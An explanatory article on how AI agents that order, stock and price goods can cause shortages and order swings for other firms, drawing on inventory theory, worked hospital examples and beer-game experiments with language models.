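# How AI agents that buy, stock, schedule and price can cause shortages for others

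## What an operations agent optimises and what it leaves out

An operations agent is software that decides, on a firm's behalf, how much to order, how much stock to hold, which slots to book or what price to charge. It may be a formula a few lines long or a large language model like those behind chatbots. Firms have long used the simpler kind, and by 2026 some let software place most of their orders without a person's approval. A firm normally judges its agent by the firm's own costs or profit. But firms share suppliers, warehouses and delivery slots, so an order that suits one firm can leave too little for others.

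### Kinds of agent and what firms let them decide

The oldest kind of operations agent is a fixed rule. A common one, the (s, S) rule, orders enough to bring stock back up to a level S whenever it falls to a lower level s. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules as needing little computation and widely deployed, usually with a person making the final decision. The rules tend to assume steady demand and known delivery times, so somebody has to step in when either changes.

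A trained policy replaces the hand-written formula with a neural network. The developers replay past sales on a simulated shelf, let the network choose the orders, add up what those orders would have cost, and adjust the network to reduce that cost. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2025 one such policy managed replenishment for every product that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, itself sells on its Tmall platform. The policy makes regular decisions for over a million combinations of product and warehouse, covering more than 100,000 products and about 20 warehouses. Alibaba aims to retrain it every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data.

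A language-model agent can work without training on the firm's data. It takes a description of the situation (stock on hand, past sales, the date, what the product is) and returns an order. Baek and colleagues compared language models with a fixed rule on 1,320 simulated inventory problems. On a normalised profit scale, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494 alone, and the rule scored 0.445. The model scored 0.538 when it was given the rule's suggestion and could override it. It was good at detecting sudden shifts in demand and orders that had gone missing, and it could use the fact that swimwear is seasonal. The rule was more exact when deliveries took a long but predictable time.

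Letting language models run a whole supply chain without human involvement is a more recent idea. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* that this had already happened, "at least in the lab".

Outside the lab, firms differ in how much they let agents decide. At DashMart, a convenience store chain owned by the delivery company DoorDash, software from the startup Atomic now automates 90% of purchasing across hundreds of locations, and employees handle the exceptions it flags, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes systems that trigger replenishment orders, choose suppliers within set limits, reserve stock and in some cases authorise the payment. Walmart uses agents to decide where to hold inventory and to coordinate delivery.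 Microsoft, which wants more than 100 agents working in its supply chain by the end of 2026, describes a more advisory role, in which one agent recommends transport modes and routes. Romano (2026), in *From Automation to Autonomy*, finds that procurement staff are still responsible for choosing suppliers, making commercial trade-offs and handling high-value exceptions.

Firms most readily let AI agents decide how many units to order from an already approved supplier, and when to order them. These routine orders are also how one buyer takes supply away from another.

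### The cost that the agent minimises

Most ordering agents, of whatever kind, work to some version of the same sum. For each week:

> cost = c × (units ordered) + h × (units left over) + b × (units short)

Here c is the purchase price, h is the cost of keeping one unit for a week, and b is what the firm itself loses for each unit it lacks, such as the profit on a lost sale. Xie and colleagues give the last two terms as the standard objective in inventory theory. Baek and colleagues score profit (the margin on units sold, minus the holding cost), which expresses the same trade-off as a gain to maximise rather than a cost to minimise.

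In practice, b is hard to estimate, partly because a shop cannot directly observe the sales it missed while its shelf was empty. Alibaba therefore scores its policy on two things it can measure on its own shelves, the share of days that end out of stock and the average time a unit waits before it sells. In one internal test, a one-point cut in the out-of-stock share was worth roughly as much as a two-day cut in the average wait.

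The agent should be more cautious the larger b is relative to h. One more unit is worth stocking as long as the chance of needing it, times b, exceeds the chance of not needing it, times h. For a single period, the firm should therefore hold enough stock to meet all demand with probability b/(b + h). If a missing unit costs b = 50 and a spare one costs h = 1, that probability is 50/51, or about 98%. An agent that holds a lot of spare stock may therefore be minimising its owner's expected costs.

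Delay makes the calculation harder. In inventory theory, the lead time is the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods, and the supply line is what the firm has ordered but not yet received. Safety stock is stock held above expected demand to cover surprises. The order-up-to policy, or base-stock policy, combines these ideas. The firm sets a target, adds its stock on hand to the supply line, subtracts any orders it still owes its own customers, and orders enough to bring the total up to the target.

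Suppose a shop sells 10 cases a week, orders once a week and waits two weeks for delivery. Next week's order will arrive three weeks from now, so the stock on hand and on order, including today's order, has to last until then. The target is 30 cases plus, say, 6 of safety stock, for a total of 36. With 9 cases on the shelf, 20 on the way and no unfilled orders, the shop orders 7. The Alibaba policy works the same way, except that the neural network sets the target and revises it as conditions change.

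Agents that book slots or set prices work with other quantities, such as fees, waiting time and revenue, but these too normally cover just one firm.

### Two hospitals and one supplier

An externality is a loss or benefit from a decision that falls on others instead of the decision-maker. A scarcity externality is a loss of this kind that occurs when one buyer's or seller's decision leaves less supply for others.

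A small example shows how large such a loss can be. A supplier can deliver 120 units of a drug each week. Hospital A and hospital B need 50 each, which leaves 20 to spare. Hospital A's agent orders 80 as a precaution, and its order arrives first. The supplier fills orders in sequence, which is a crude form of rationing (dividing supply among buyers when orders exceed it and the price does not rise to close the gap). Hospital B orders 50 and gets 40. For either hospital, holding a spare unit for the week costs 1 and a missing unit costs 50. We can ignore the purchase price if hospital A will use the extra units later and would have bought them anyway.

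| | Needs | Orders | Receives | Left over | Short | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 500 |

Hospital A's objective comes to 30 and does not include the 500. If its agent had ordered 50, neither hospital would have had any cost. The larger order is still sensible for hospital A if it is unsure of its own demand or of next week's delivery. Thirty spare units cost 30 to hold, so they are worth holding if they prevent, on average, a shortage of more than 0.6 units.

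Hospital A could have ordered 70 units, including some spare stock, and still left hospital B its full 50. Each unit beyond 70 costs hospital A 1 and hospital B 50. The example is therefore not an argument against safety stock in general, and any charge for the harm would have to depend on how tight supply is.

Hospital B's agent does count the 500, but too late to help. It ordered exactly what it needed, and on its own it can only order earlier or order more next time.

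If one owner ran both hospitals, it would have more reason to move surplus stock from one to the other. Walmart (2025) describes a system in Mexico City that reroutes supply when one of its stores has too much stock, sending it to the stores that need it most. The company says the system has saved more than $55 million so far. A firm has much less reason to do the same for a competitor's customers, since most of the benefit would go to the competitor.

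The usual controls on purchasing software would not catch the problem either. Zhang wants firms to build spending limits, lists of approved suppliers, substitution rules and triggers for human review into their systems before an agent may buy. These are reasonable precautions against an agent that exceeds its authority, but Hospital A's order for 80 units could pass all of them.

### Omitted costs and misjudged dynamics

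Hospital B's shortage could also have come from a wrong supply figure. Suppose hospital A's agent has instructions to minimise the two hospitals' combined costs, but it uses a figure of 200 units a week for the supplier's stock, which is too high. It again orders 80, which would leave enough for hospital B to get its 50 if the figure were right. Hospital B is again 10 short, and the supplier's records look the same as before.

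In the original case, the agent might have predicted hospital B's shortage exactly and still ordered 80 units, because its objective omits other buyers. In the new case, the objective is complete but the agent misjudges how the system will respond. Better forecasts help with a misjudgement, but they may make an omission worse, since an agent that can foresee the supplier running out has a reason to order sooner. Adding hospital B's loss to the objective deals with the omission but does not correct the misjudgement. A firm often pays for part of its own agent's mistakes, if only in surplus stock, so it has some reason to correct them. It has no such financial incentive when the cost falls entirely on someone else.

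There is good evidence that language models misjudge ordering systems. Baek and colleagues found that the models can lose track of goods on order. Their test has one firm and no other buyers, so neglect of other buyers cannot explain the error. An agent that forgets the 20 cases already on their way to the shop would order 27 more when 7 would do.

The same error occurs in a chain of several firms. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next level up the chain. The players share the goal of meeting demand at the lowest total cost for the whole chain. Off-the-shelf models still neglected the supply line (orders placed but not yet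 received) and overreacted to backlogs.

This may not be purely a case of misjudgement, because the instructions are ambiguous. The example prompt for the retailer asks the model to minimise "your total supply chain costs" but lists only the retailer's own costs, which are 0.50 a week for each case in stock and 1.00 for each case it owes. A model could reasonably read that as an instruction to minimise the retailer's costs alone. Ignoring goods already on the way is a mistake on either reading, because it raises the retailer's own costs too. It is hard to tell from this set-up how much of the remaining cost came from such mistakes and how much from the narrower reading.

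A better test would keep the model and its information the same and change only whose costs count towards its score. Long and colleagues define the two scores needed. An agent's reward is either minus its own holding and backorder costs over the whole game or minus the sum of those costs across all four tiers.

Misjudgement may well shrink as models improve. In their article on the same experiments, Long and colleagues observed that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, frequently applied the order-up-to policy, while older models often failed to give a coherent reason for their orders. We have no similar reason to expect omitted costs to shrink, because making an agent more capable does not add a term for hospital B to its objective.

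Both causes can occur in the same software. In the simulation that Xie and colleagues describe, the supplier never runs out, every order arrives in full after the lead time, and there are no other buyers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an earlier Alibaba system did allow for short deliveries, but only as uncertainty about how much Alibaba would receive. A policy trained with unlimited supply cannot learn that its orders reduce what is left for others, and its score does not count that effect. To make the policy leave enough for other buyers, a developer would have to change both the simulation and the score.

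## How small changes in demand become large swings in orders

A supplier usually sees the orders it receives but not the sales behind them. When a shop's ordering agent reacts to a busy week by ordering more than the shop sold, the supplier sees a bigger jump in demand than the shop did, and may increase its own orders by even more. This is called the bullwhip effect, in which order swings grow at each tier, or level, of the supply chain, for example from retailer to wholesaler to factory.

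Executives at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble coined the name "bullwhip effect", according to the textbook chapter *The Bullwhip Effect* by Chen, Drezner and colleagues. Shoppers bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, but retailers' orders for them varied a good deal, and wholesalers' orders to P&G varied even more.

The usual measure of this amplification is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a tier's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. Variance averages squared distances from the mean, so the ratio makes swings look larger than they are in units of goods. A ratio of 100 means that orders typically stray 10 times as far from their average as demand does from its own.

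### The beer game

The beer game, which MIT developed to teach management students, produces large swings in orders even though customer demand barely changes. Each week the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory fill as many orders as their stock allows. Each then orders more beer from the tier above, except the factory, which brews its own. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Owing a case costs a player twice as much as keeping one in stock. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk to each other.

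The classic experiment with the game appears in Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a working paper that *Management Science* published in 1989. Each player starts with 12 cases. Customers buy 4 cases a week at first and 8 a week from week 5 on, so the chain has to adjust to only one change in demand.

Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives, after discarding games with too many bookkeeping errors. Retailers' orders peaked in week 16 on average. Factories' orders peaked in week 20, at 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. Factories' orders had 5.5 times the variance of retailers' orders. Teams spent about ten times what they would have spent using a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and no extra information. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although their own orders had caused them.

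### Four operational causes

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) proved in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* that firms can produce the bullwhip effect even when they correctly minimise their own costs. Software that orders better than people do might therefore not cure the problem.

They began with four conditions under which the effect disappears: the firm does not use past demand to forecast, its supplier never runs out and always delivers after the same delay, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the purchase price never changes. The best policy is then an order-up-to policy with a fixed target, so each order replaces what the firm has just sold, and orders vary exactly as much as demand. Each of the four causes comes from dropping one of these conditions.

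The first is forecasting, which Lee and colleagues call demand signal processing. The shop from the earlier example sells 10 cases a week and aims to have 36 on the shelf and on order, enough for three weeks plus 6 spare. One week it sells 13. If the shop takes this as a sign that demand has grown and raises its weekly forecast from 10 to 11, its target rises to 39, one more case for each of the three weeks. It then orders 13 cases to replace what it sold and 3 to reach the new target, so a rise of 3 cases in sales increases its order by 6, from 10 to 16.

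The shop may be right to do this. In Lee and colleagues' model, a share ρ of any rise in demand carries over to the next week, so a good week predicts another. For ρ = 0.5, their formula gives a bullwhip ratio of 1.75 if goods arrive at once and 2.64 if they take two weeks. The ratio grows with the lead time because the shop has to prepare for more weeks of changed demand.

Batching is the second cause. If each order has a fixed cost, such as hiring a lorry, a firm saves money by ordering less often and in larger amounts. The supplier then receives no orders for a while, followed by a big one. The swings are larger when the supplier's customers order at the same time. Suppose ten shops each sell 10 cases a week on average, with a variance of 4, and each orders once every four weeks. By the formulas of Lee and colleagues, the variance of their combined orders is 11 times that of their combined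 sales if they spread their orders as evenly as possible over the four weeks, 76 times if each shop picks its week at random, and 751 times if they all order in the same week. Lee and colleagues describe ordering at the same time as quite common. Many assembly plants ran their planning software on the same monthly cycle, and some manufacturers received over 70% of a month's orders in its last week. AI ordering agents would cause the same problem if different firms ran them on the same schedule.

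Changing prices are the third cause. When a supplier alternates between a low price and a high one, a retailer does best to stock up at the low price and then buy little or nothing until its stock runs down. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the retailer restocks to 100 units when the price is low and to only 30 when it is high. It orders nothing for several periods after each discount, though its customers keep buying at the same rate.

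Rationing is the fourth cause, since buyers who expect a shortage order more than they need.

These swings can occur without anyone making a mistake. The retailer gains from reacting to a busy week, filling a lorry and buying at a discount, while most of the cost of the swings falls on firms further up the supply chain. As in the hospital example, the buyer's decision omits a cost to others. Lee and colleagues list unplanned purchases of raw materials, overtime, idle capacity, extra warehousing and premium shipping, and cite trade estimates that put the excess cost at 12.5% to 25%.

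It is less clear how common the effect is outside the classroom. In theory a manufacturer can use its stock to keep production steadier than sales, but Lee and colleagues cite studies of macroeconomic data, including Blanchard (1983), that found production varied more than demand. Long and colleagues, citing Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007), note that the effect's prevalence and size differ between business settings. The effect is therefore a tendency that is stronger in some chains than in others, and we should not assume that every chain amplifies demand by a standard factor.

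### How much forecasting alone can add

A firm can amplify demand even when there is nothing to forecast. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, considered a retailer that uses an order-up-to policy and forecasts demand by averaging its sales over the past p weeks. If demand in one week says nothing about demand in the next, the result is

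> Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

where L is the lead time in weeks.

The derivation is short. Leaving safety stock aside, the firm's target is L times its average weekly sales. Each week the newest sales figure enters the average and the oldest drops out, so the target moves by L/p times the difference between the two. The firm orders what it has just sold plus this change in the target:

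> order = (1 + L/p) × (latest sales) − (L/p) × (sales p weeks earlier)

Because the two sales figures are independent, the variance of the order is the variance of demand times (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)². Expanding this gives the right-hand side of the bound. Continually re-estimating how much safety stock the firm needs can only add to the variance. The derivation assumes the firm can return unwanted goods for free, which is unrealistic, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this made little difference.

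With a lead time of four weeks and an eight-week average, the ratio is at least 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the firm averages only the last four weeks, it is at least 5. An agent that weights recent sales heavily is in effect using a small p, so it looks responsive to its owner but adds noise to the orders its supplier receives.

If three tiers do this in turn, each forecasting from the orders it receives, the minimum ratio is 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 15.6. The true ratio is higher because each tier's orders are no longer independent from week to week. Following the order equation through all three tiers gives about 24.

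If all three tiers forecast from customer sales instead, they all base their corrections on the same average. Their lead times add up, and the chain behaves like a single firm with a 12-week lead time. The formula gives 1 + 3 + 4.5 = 8.5. Sharing sales data removes much of the amplification, but a good deal remains because each tier still reacts to noise and has to wait for its goods.

### Forgetting what is already on the way

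The formula assumes that firms keep perfect count of the goods they have ordered but not yet received, which Sterman's players did not do. Sterman compares them to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives and the table fills up with extra meals.

To measure how far players made this mistake, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

> order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

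The number α is the share of any gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account. The best value for both is 1. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a β above two-thirds. The fitted rule explained 71% of the variance in a typical player's orders.

In the earlier shop example, the right order was 7 cases, with 20 already on the way. If the shop counts only 34% of those 20, it orders about 20 more instead of 7. When the extra cases arrive, it has far too many and stops ordering.

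Lee and colleagues agreed that this was part of what happens in the beer game, but offered a second explanation: players don't know the pattern of demand, so they can reasonably take a rise in orders as a sign that demand has changed. Later experiments limit how much this can explain. Croson and Donohue (2006), as summarised by Long and colleagues, removed the usual operational causes and still found the bullwhip effect, which they traced in part to players undercounting orders they had placed but not yet received.

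Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran a similar version of the game with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and two stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Customer demand varied at random between 0 and 8 cases a week, with no trend. Each set-up had 32 runs of 20 weeks. In single-model teams, the variance of orders rose by 74% to 82% along the chain. It rose about as much for the reasoning models as for the others, though the reasoning models had lower total costs (487 for DeepSeek-R1 against 751 for DeepSeek-V3, and 567 for GPT-5 against 642 for GPT-4.1).

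The researchers then ran a regression based on Sterman's, which estimates how an agent's order responds to its stock and to its supply line. An agent that fully counts its supply line should cut its order as much for a case on the way as for a case on the shelf. The models cut it less for a case on the way. This held in all 24 combinations of model family, team and information, with a p-value below 0.001 in each. Jiang and colleagues published these p-values without the coefficients, so it is well established that the models undercount cases on the way, but we don't know by how much and cannot compare the result with Sterman's 0.34.

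Software other than language models can also have this fault. Two policies that Jiang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error on a numerical reward) undercounted the supply line and amplified changes in demand. A simple formula that tracked recent demand and subtracted incoming deliveries did neither to a statistically significant degree.

When Jiang and colleagues replaced one agent upstream of the retailer with a stronger model and left the others unchanged, that agent's costs fell, but the others' combined costs rose by more, so the total cost of the supply chain increased. The stronger model was better at protecting its own position with the distorted information it had.

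The problem disappeared once every agent could see the stock and unfilled orders of all four tiers. Total costs also fell, from 751 to 585 for DeepSeek-V3. But the prompt for this condition also told the agents to use the information "to make globally optimal decisions", while the prompt for the other condition did not mention the rest of the chain's costs. The improvement may come from the added information, the different instructions, or both. The agents undercounted the supply line in both conditions.

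### The same game thirty times

A firm that tests an ordering agent once may get a misleading result. Long and colleagues had each language model play a 25-week beer game 30 times, with the same customer demand and prompts in every run. They compared the results with those of student teams at Georgia Tech.

| Players | Games | Mean cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 30 | 3,927 | 8,644 |
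| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 30 | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 30 | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Student teams | 6 | 6,239 | 14,755 |

The student average is the mean of the six team costs that Long and colleagues list. They report it as 6,739 and exclude a seventh team, whose cost was almost 80,000.

All three models beat the students on average, but very bad games by two student teams account for much of the gap. The other four teams spent between 1,583 and 3,739, all less than GPT-5 mini's average, and the best team matched Qwen's average. The pattern was the same in a 20-week version with eleven student teams, where GPT-5 mini's mean cost of 2,142 was a third below the students' mean of 3,207 but above their median of 1,735.

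Other comparisons also suggest that people differ from models mainly in their worst games. In the human data that Jiang and colleagues used, the mean variance of orders was in the thousands, but the median was between 18 and 31, close to the models' medians. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested language models on nine published experiments from operations management. The models usually reproduced the direction of the human effect but not the spread of human answers. A chain run by language models is therefore a poor guide to how badly a human chain can go wrong. The comparison with Jiang and colleagues' human data does suggest that models avoid some of the worst human failures, at least in this game.

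They still fail unpredictably. GPT-5 mini's most expensive game cost more than twice its average, although nothing about the task had changed. Long and colleagues call the underlying problem "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a tier's orders vary from week to week within one game. Agent bullwhip concerns how much the order for a given week varies between repeated games with identical demand. Write q(k, t, r) for the order that tier k places in week t of run r, and take the variance over runs:

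> σ²(k, t) = variance of q(k, t, r) across runs r

Agent bullwhip occurs when the variance in orders across repeated runs grows from one tier of the supply chain to the next in the same week, or from one week to the next at the same tier. With Qwen-3 4B, the most consistent of the three models, the variance grew in both ways. In week 15, the retailer's orders were almost the same in every run, while the distributor's and factory's orders varied widely between runs.

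Long and colleagues held demand at 4 cases a week for the whole game to rule it out as the source of the swings in orders. Orders still varied more widely further up the chain and as the game went on, so all of that variation came from the agents.

Long and colleagues tried to make the models' orders more consistent with a common remedy for erratic language models, which is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Neither 10 samples per order nor 100 made the runs noticeably more alike, and using the median answer gave similar results. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy. If a model tends to overreact to a backlog, most of its answers will be overreactions, however many times it is asked.

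Their mathematical model suggests another reason. It treats each agent as following an order-up-to policy with a smoothed forecast, plus some random error in the target. Errors at one tier become part of the demand at the next, where forecasting amplifies them just as it amplifies real changes in demand. Suppose the lead time is three weeks, the forecast gives the latest order a weight of 0.2, and each agent's error has a variance of 1, which means a typical error of about one case. Their formula then gives an order variance of at least 2 at the retailer, 8.6 at the wholesaler, 31 at the distributor and 103 at the factory. The factory's orders would typically swing by at least ten cases, even with no change in customer demand. Voting would have to remove nearly all of the error to keep those orders steady.

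The experiment does not show which explanation matters more. Both imply that a firm cannot judge an ordering agent by its performance at the retail end of the chain, where it looks most reliable. Budget limits, shared demand data and extra training each improved results in the same simulation, so the instability is not a fixed property of language models.

### Ordering in bursts

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested newer models in a supply chain with different rules. Four agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods, and Amar scores each company on its own final cash and stock. Customers want 12 units a period, give or take 3. An order normally takes three periods to arrive. A company that runs short loses the sale, whereas in the beer game it would have to deliver the goods later. In half of the games, a fire destroys the supplier's stock in period 5 and stops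 its production until period 8.

Amar compared three small reasoning models with two fixed rules. One rule, pass-through, orders exactly what the company's customer has just ordered. The other is a textbook order-up-to policy with a smoothed forecast. The table shows the average bullwhip ratio over three random demand sequences.

| | Retailer, no fire | Supplier, no fire | Retailer, fire | Supplier, fire |
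|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Order-up-to policy | 5.8 | 40.9 | 7.1 | 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 | 24.7 | 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 | 8.0 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 85.4 |

The variance of the models' orders was 7 to 25 times that of demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. The textbook policy also reached 41 times at the supplier without a fire and 120 times with one. The models' orders varied more than that policy's at the retailer, and sometimes more and sometimes less at the supplier. The pass-through rule, the simplest, produced the steadiest orders and still met all customer demand. It suits this game because demand has no trend. After a lasting rise in demand, a company using it would never rebuild the stock it lost while waiting for larger deliveries.

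Most of the models' amplification came from batching, or placing occasional large orders. In one typical game GPT-6 Luna, as retailer, ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. Luna and DeepSeek ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, compared with 17% for the order-up-to policy. In Lee and colleagues' theory, a firm batches because each order has a fixed cost. Orders here had no fixed cost, so batching saved the retailer nothing on ordering. The models' explanations mentioned goods in transit. The models seem to have taken these goods into account, waited until the supply line looked too small, and then ordered a lot at once.

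The agents could also post public messages, and used most of them to share their orders, stock and forecasts. Demand still grew more variable up the chain, so communication was evidently not enough to make them coordinate.

Amar's most useful finding may be that these averages support few conclusions. When she reran the Luna games with the same demand and prompts, the supplier's ratio in one game with the fire went from 8.0 to 134.2, a 17-fold difference. In another, the factory's went from 6.9 to 113.4. The fire seems to have multiplied Luna's amplification at the factory by about six in the second set of runs, but to have had almost no effect in the first.

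Technical failures made matters worse at first. When a model did not return an answer, the software recorded an order of zero. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions in the first round. Amar separated out these failures and repeated the runs, after which seven failures remained. A real supplier could not tell a crashed agent from one that had decided not to buy, because neither sends an order.

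The tests used only three demand sequences and 12 periods per game, so we can trust the direction of these results much more than their size. Both models that Amar reran amplified demand at every tier in both rounds, and DeepSeek amplified it more than the textbook policy each time. The experiments by Long and by Jiang and their colleagues, which used more runs and different models, had results in the same direction. We can reasonably conclude that off-the-shelf language models tend to amplify demand when each runs one tier of a chain and sees mainly its own records. The evidence does not support ranking the models or forecasting how large the swings would be in a given industry.

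These results may also not apply to the strongest current models. Amar used small models on a low reasoning setting, and the most capable model in any of the three studies was GPT-5. Within model families, the stronger versions had lower costs. But GPT-5 teams still amplified demand, and Qwen-3 4B beat the larger GPT-5 mini, so general capability does not reliably predict performance on this task.

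The simulated supply chains are simpler than real ones, so they may exaggerate some problems and miss others. They have no person to review strange orders, as many firms would require, and no conventional inventory software between the model and the supplier. They also have only one product, and each supplier has only one customer. Because no second buyer competes for the same stock, none of these experiments directly measures how one firm's erratic orders affect another firm.

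### From order swings to shortages and gluts

In the earlier example of two hospitals, uneven orders from one can cause a shortage at the other. Suppose the drug spoils too quickly for the supplier to carry unsold units into the next week. Hospital B still orders the 50 units it needs each week. Hospital A also needs 50 on average, but its agent now orders 80 one week and 20 the next. Total orders average 100 units a week, which is below the supplier's capacity of 120. But in the weeks when hospital A orders 80, hospital B is again left 10 units short if hospital A's order arrives first, at a cost of 500. In the weeks when hospital A orders 20, 50 units go to waste. If hospital A ordered 50 units every week, there would be no shortage, and waste would fall from 50 units a fortnight to 40.

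If the drug does keep, the supplier can save units from the quiet weeks and deliver everything in the busy ones. Hospital B then avoids a shortage, but somebody has to pay for the extra stock. Swings in orders cause shortages when the supplier lacks the spare stock or capacity to absorb them, and raise costs when it has them. Chen and colleagues write that, in supply chains generally, each firm has to hold more safety stock to give its customers the same service when orders swing.

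In MANGO Arena, the swings in orders mostly added costs. Final customers received at least 94% of what they ordered in every game, despite very large bullwhip ratios. But in five of the six combinations of model and condition, the whole chain scored lower than it did under the fixed rules.

In Sterman's games, the tiers ran out of stock one after another as orders climbed, starting with the retailer. The worst backlog in a game averaged 35 cases and generally came between weeks 20 and 25. By then the factories had been brewing to fill the inflated orders, and the beer arrived all at once. Stocks peaked at an average of 40 cases between weeks 25 and 30, and orders collapsed, even though customers had been buying a steady 8 cases a week.

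A supplier that treats such orders as a true measure of demand will expand when it should hold steady and cut back just before orders rise again. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a companion article by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, lists misguided capacity plans, missed production schedules, excess stock, poor service and lost revenue among the results.

Shortages also enlarge the order swings that caused them. A supplier that has run out delivers late, which lengthens its customers' lead times and so raises the bound from Chen and colleagues. With an eight-week average, a delay that grows from four weeks to six raises the minimum ratio at a single tier from 2.5 to about 3.6. A buyer whose agent adjusts correctly to the longer wait will raise its target and order more just when the supplier has the least to sell.

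## Why buyers stockpile and inflate orders when supply looks short

When a supplier starts to ration, a buyer may gain by asking for more than it wants. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, calls these inflated requests phantom orders. Buyers can also stockpile, taking goods before they need them and keeping them. Unlike a buyer who places phantom orders, a stockpiler wants the full amount it orders.

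### Two hospitals and 80 units

Hospitals A and B each need 50 units of a drug a week. Their supplier can normally deliver 120, but a fault cuts this to 80. In the earlier example, the supplier filled orders in sequence. Suppose it now divides the 80 units in proportion to each hospital's order. This seems fair because both get the same percentage of what they ordered. As before, a spare unit costs a hospital 1 and a missing unit costs it 50.

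| | A orders | B orders | A receives | B receives | A's cost | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both order what they need | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 500 | 500 |
| Only A inflates its order | 100 | 50 | 53.3 | 26.7 | 3 | 1,167 |
| Both inflate their orders | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 500 | 500 |

Hospital A saves 497 by doubling its order, but this costs hospital B 667. If B doubles its order too, each hospital gets 40 units again. Neither can then safely go back to ordering 50, because a hospital that did so alone would get only 26.7 units.

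Orders can also rise past 100. To receive its full 50 units, a hospital has to place five-eighths of all orders, which means ordering five-thirds as much as the other hospital. If B orders 50, A's best order is 83. B's best reply is then 139, A's is 231, and so on. Orders stop rising only when they reach an outside limit, such as a maximum order size, and at that point each hospital gets 40.

All this assumes that ordering is free and that a hospital pays only for what it receives. *Supply Chain Networks* (2026) makes the same assumptions in a mathematical model of a network of firms, each with a limit on how much it can order. When one supplier rations its customers, those that cannot order more than they need get the same amount or less than they would if everyone ordered only what they needed. The model also shows that inflated orders can force a supplier to ration even when it could have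 filled every honest order.

The same thing can happen to the hospitals. Suppose hospital A orders 100 because it fears a cut, B orders 50, and supply stays at 120. Orders total 150, so the supplier has to ration. A gets 80 and B gets 40, exactly as in the first example, although the supplier had 20 more than the two hospitals needed. Ordering extra is still worthwhile for A if it puts the chance of a cut above about 6%, because the extra order costs A 30 in spare stock if supply holds and saves it 497 if supply falls.

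Buyers who expect a shortage can cause one. During the supply disruptions of 2021, some analysts said companies were adding to the disruption by ordering too much and too early because they expected shortages (Fortune, 2021).

### What the supplier makes of inflated orders

When both hospitals order 100, the supplier receives orders for 200 units a week, twice the real demand. It can deliver 80, so it appears to be 120 units short, although the real shortage is only 20. If it expands its capacity to 200, it will have twice what it needs once rationing ends and the hospitals go back to ordering 50 each.

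The supplier's order book also overstates demand. Suppose the supplier carries unfilled orders over from week to week, and the hospitals still need whatever they missed. After four weeks the supplier has 480 units of unfilled orders, but the hospitals want only 80 of them. When supply recovers, the hospitals have good reason to cancel the other 400. The supplier may already have hired staff and bought materials to fill them.

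A supplier that expects inflated orders can mistake a genuine rise in demand for phantom orders. It will then expand too little and prolong the shortage.

It is hard to say how often phantom orders occur. Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, describe them as common in supply chains "from chemicals to computers" and say they played a major role in the collapse of the technology bubble in 2001. Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, traced the usual corporate examples to their sources and found little evidence for them. Managers at Hewlett-Packard could not tell whether resellers' orders reflected real demand. The evidence about the network equipment maker Cisco was one executive's remark that the company knew about multiple orders but "just didn't know the magnitude".

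Phantom orders could be common and still go undetected, because each one looks just like a real order until the buyer cancels it. Even then, the buyer's plans may simply have changed.

### Hoarding without a rival

The hospitals inflate their orders because they compete for the same supply. Sterman and Dogan tested whether people inflate orders even without that competition. They ran a version of the beer game in which customer demand never changed and every player knew it. Each supplier had only one customer, and production had no limit. The players therefore had nothing to gain from hoarding and should have placed the same order every week.

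Sterman reports in *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* that 22% of players placed orders more than 25 times as large as customer demand. The escalation began when a few players ordered slightly more than they needed. Their suppliers ran out and placed bigger orders too. Players who received only part of their order responded by ordering more.

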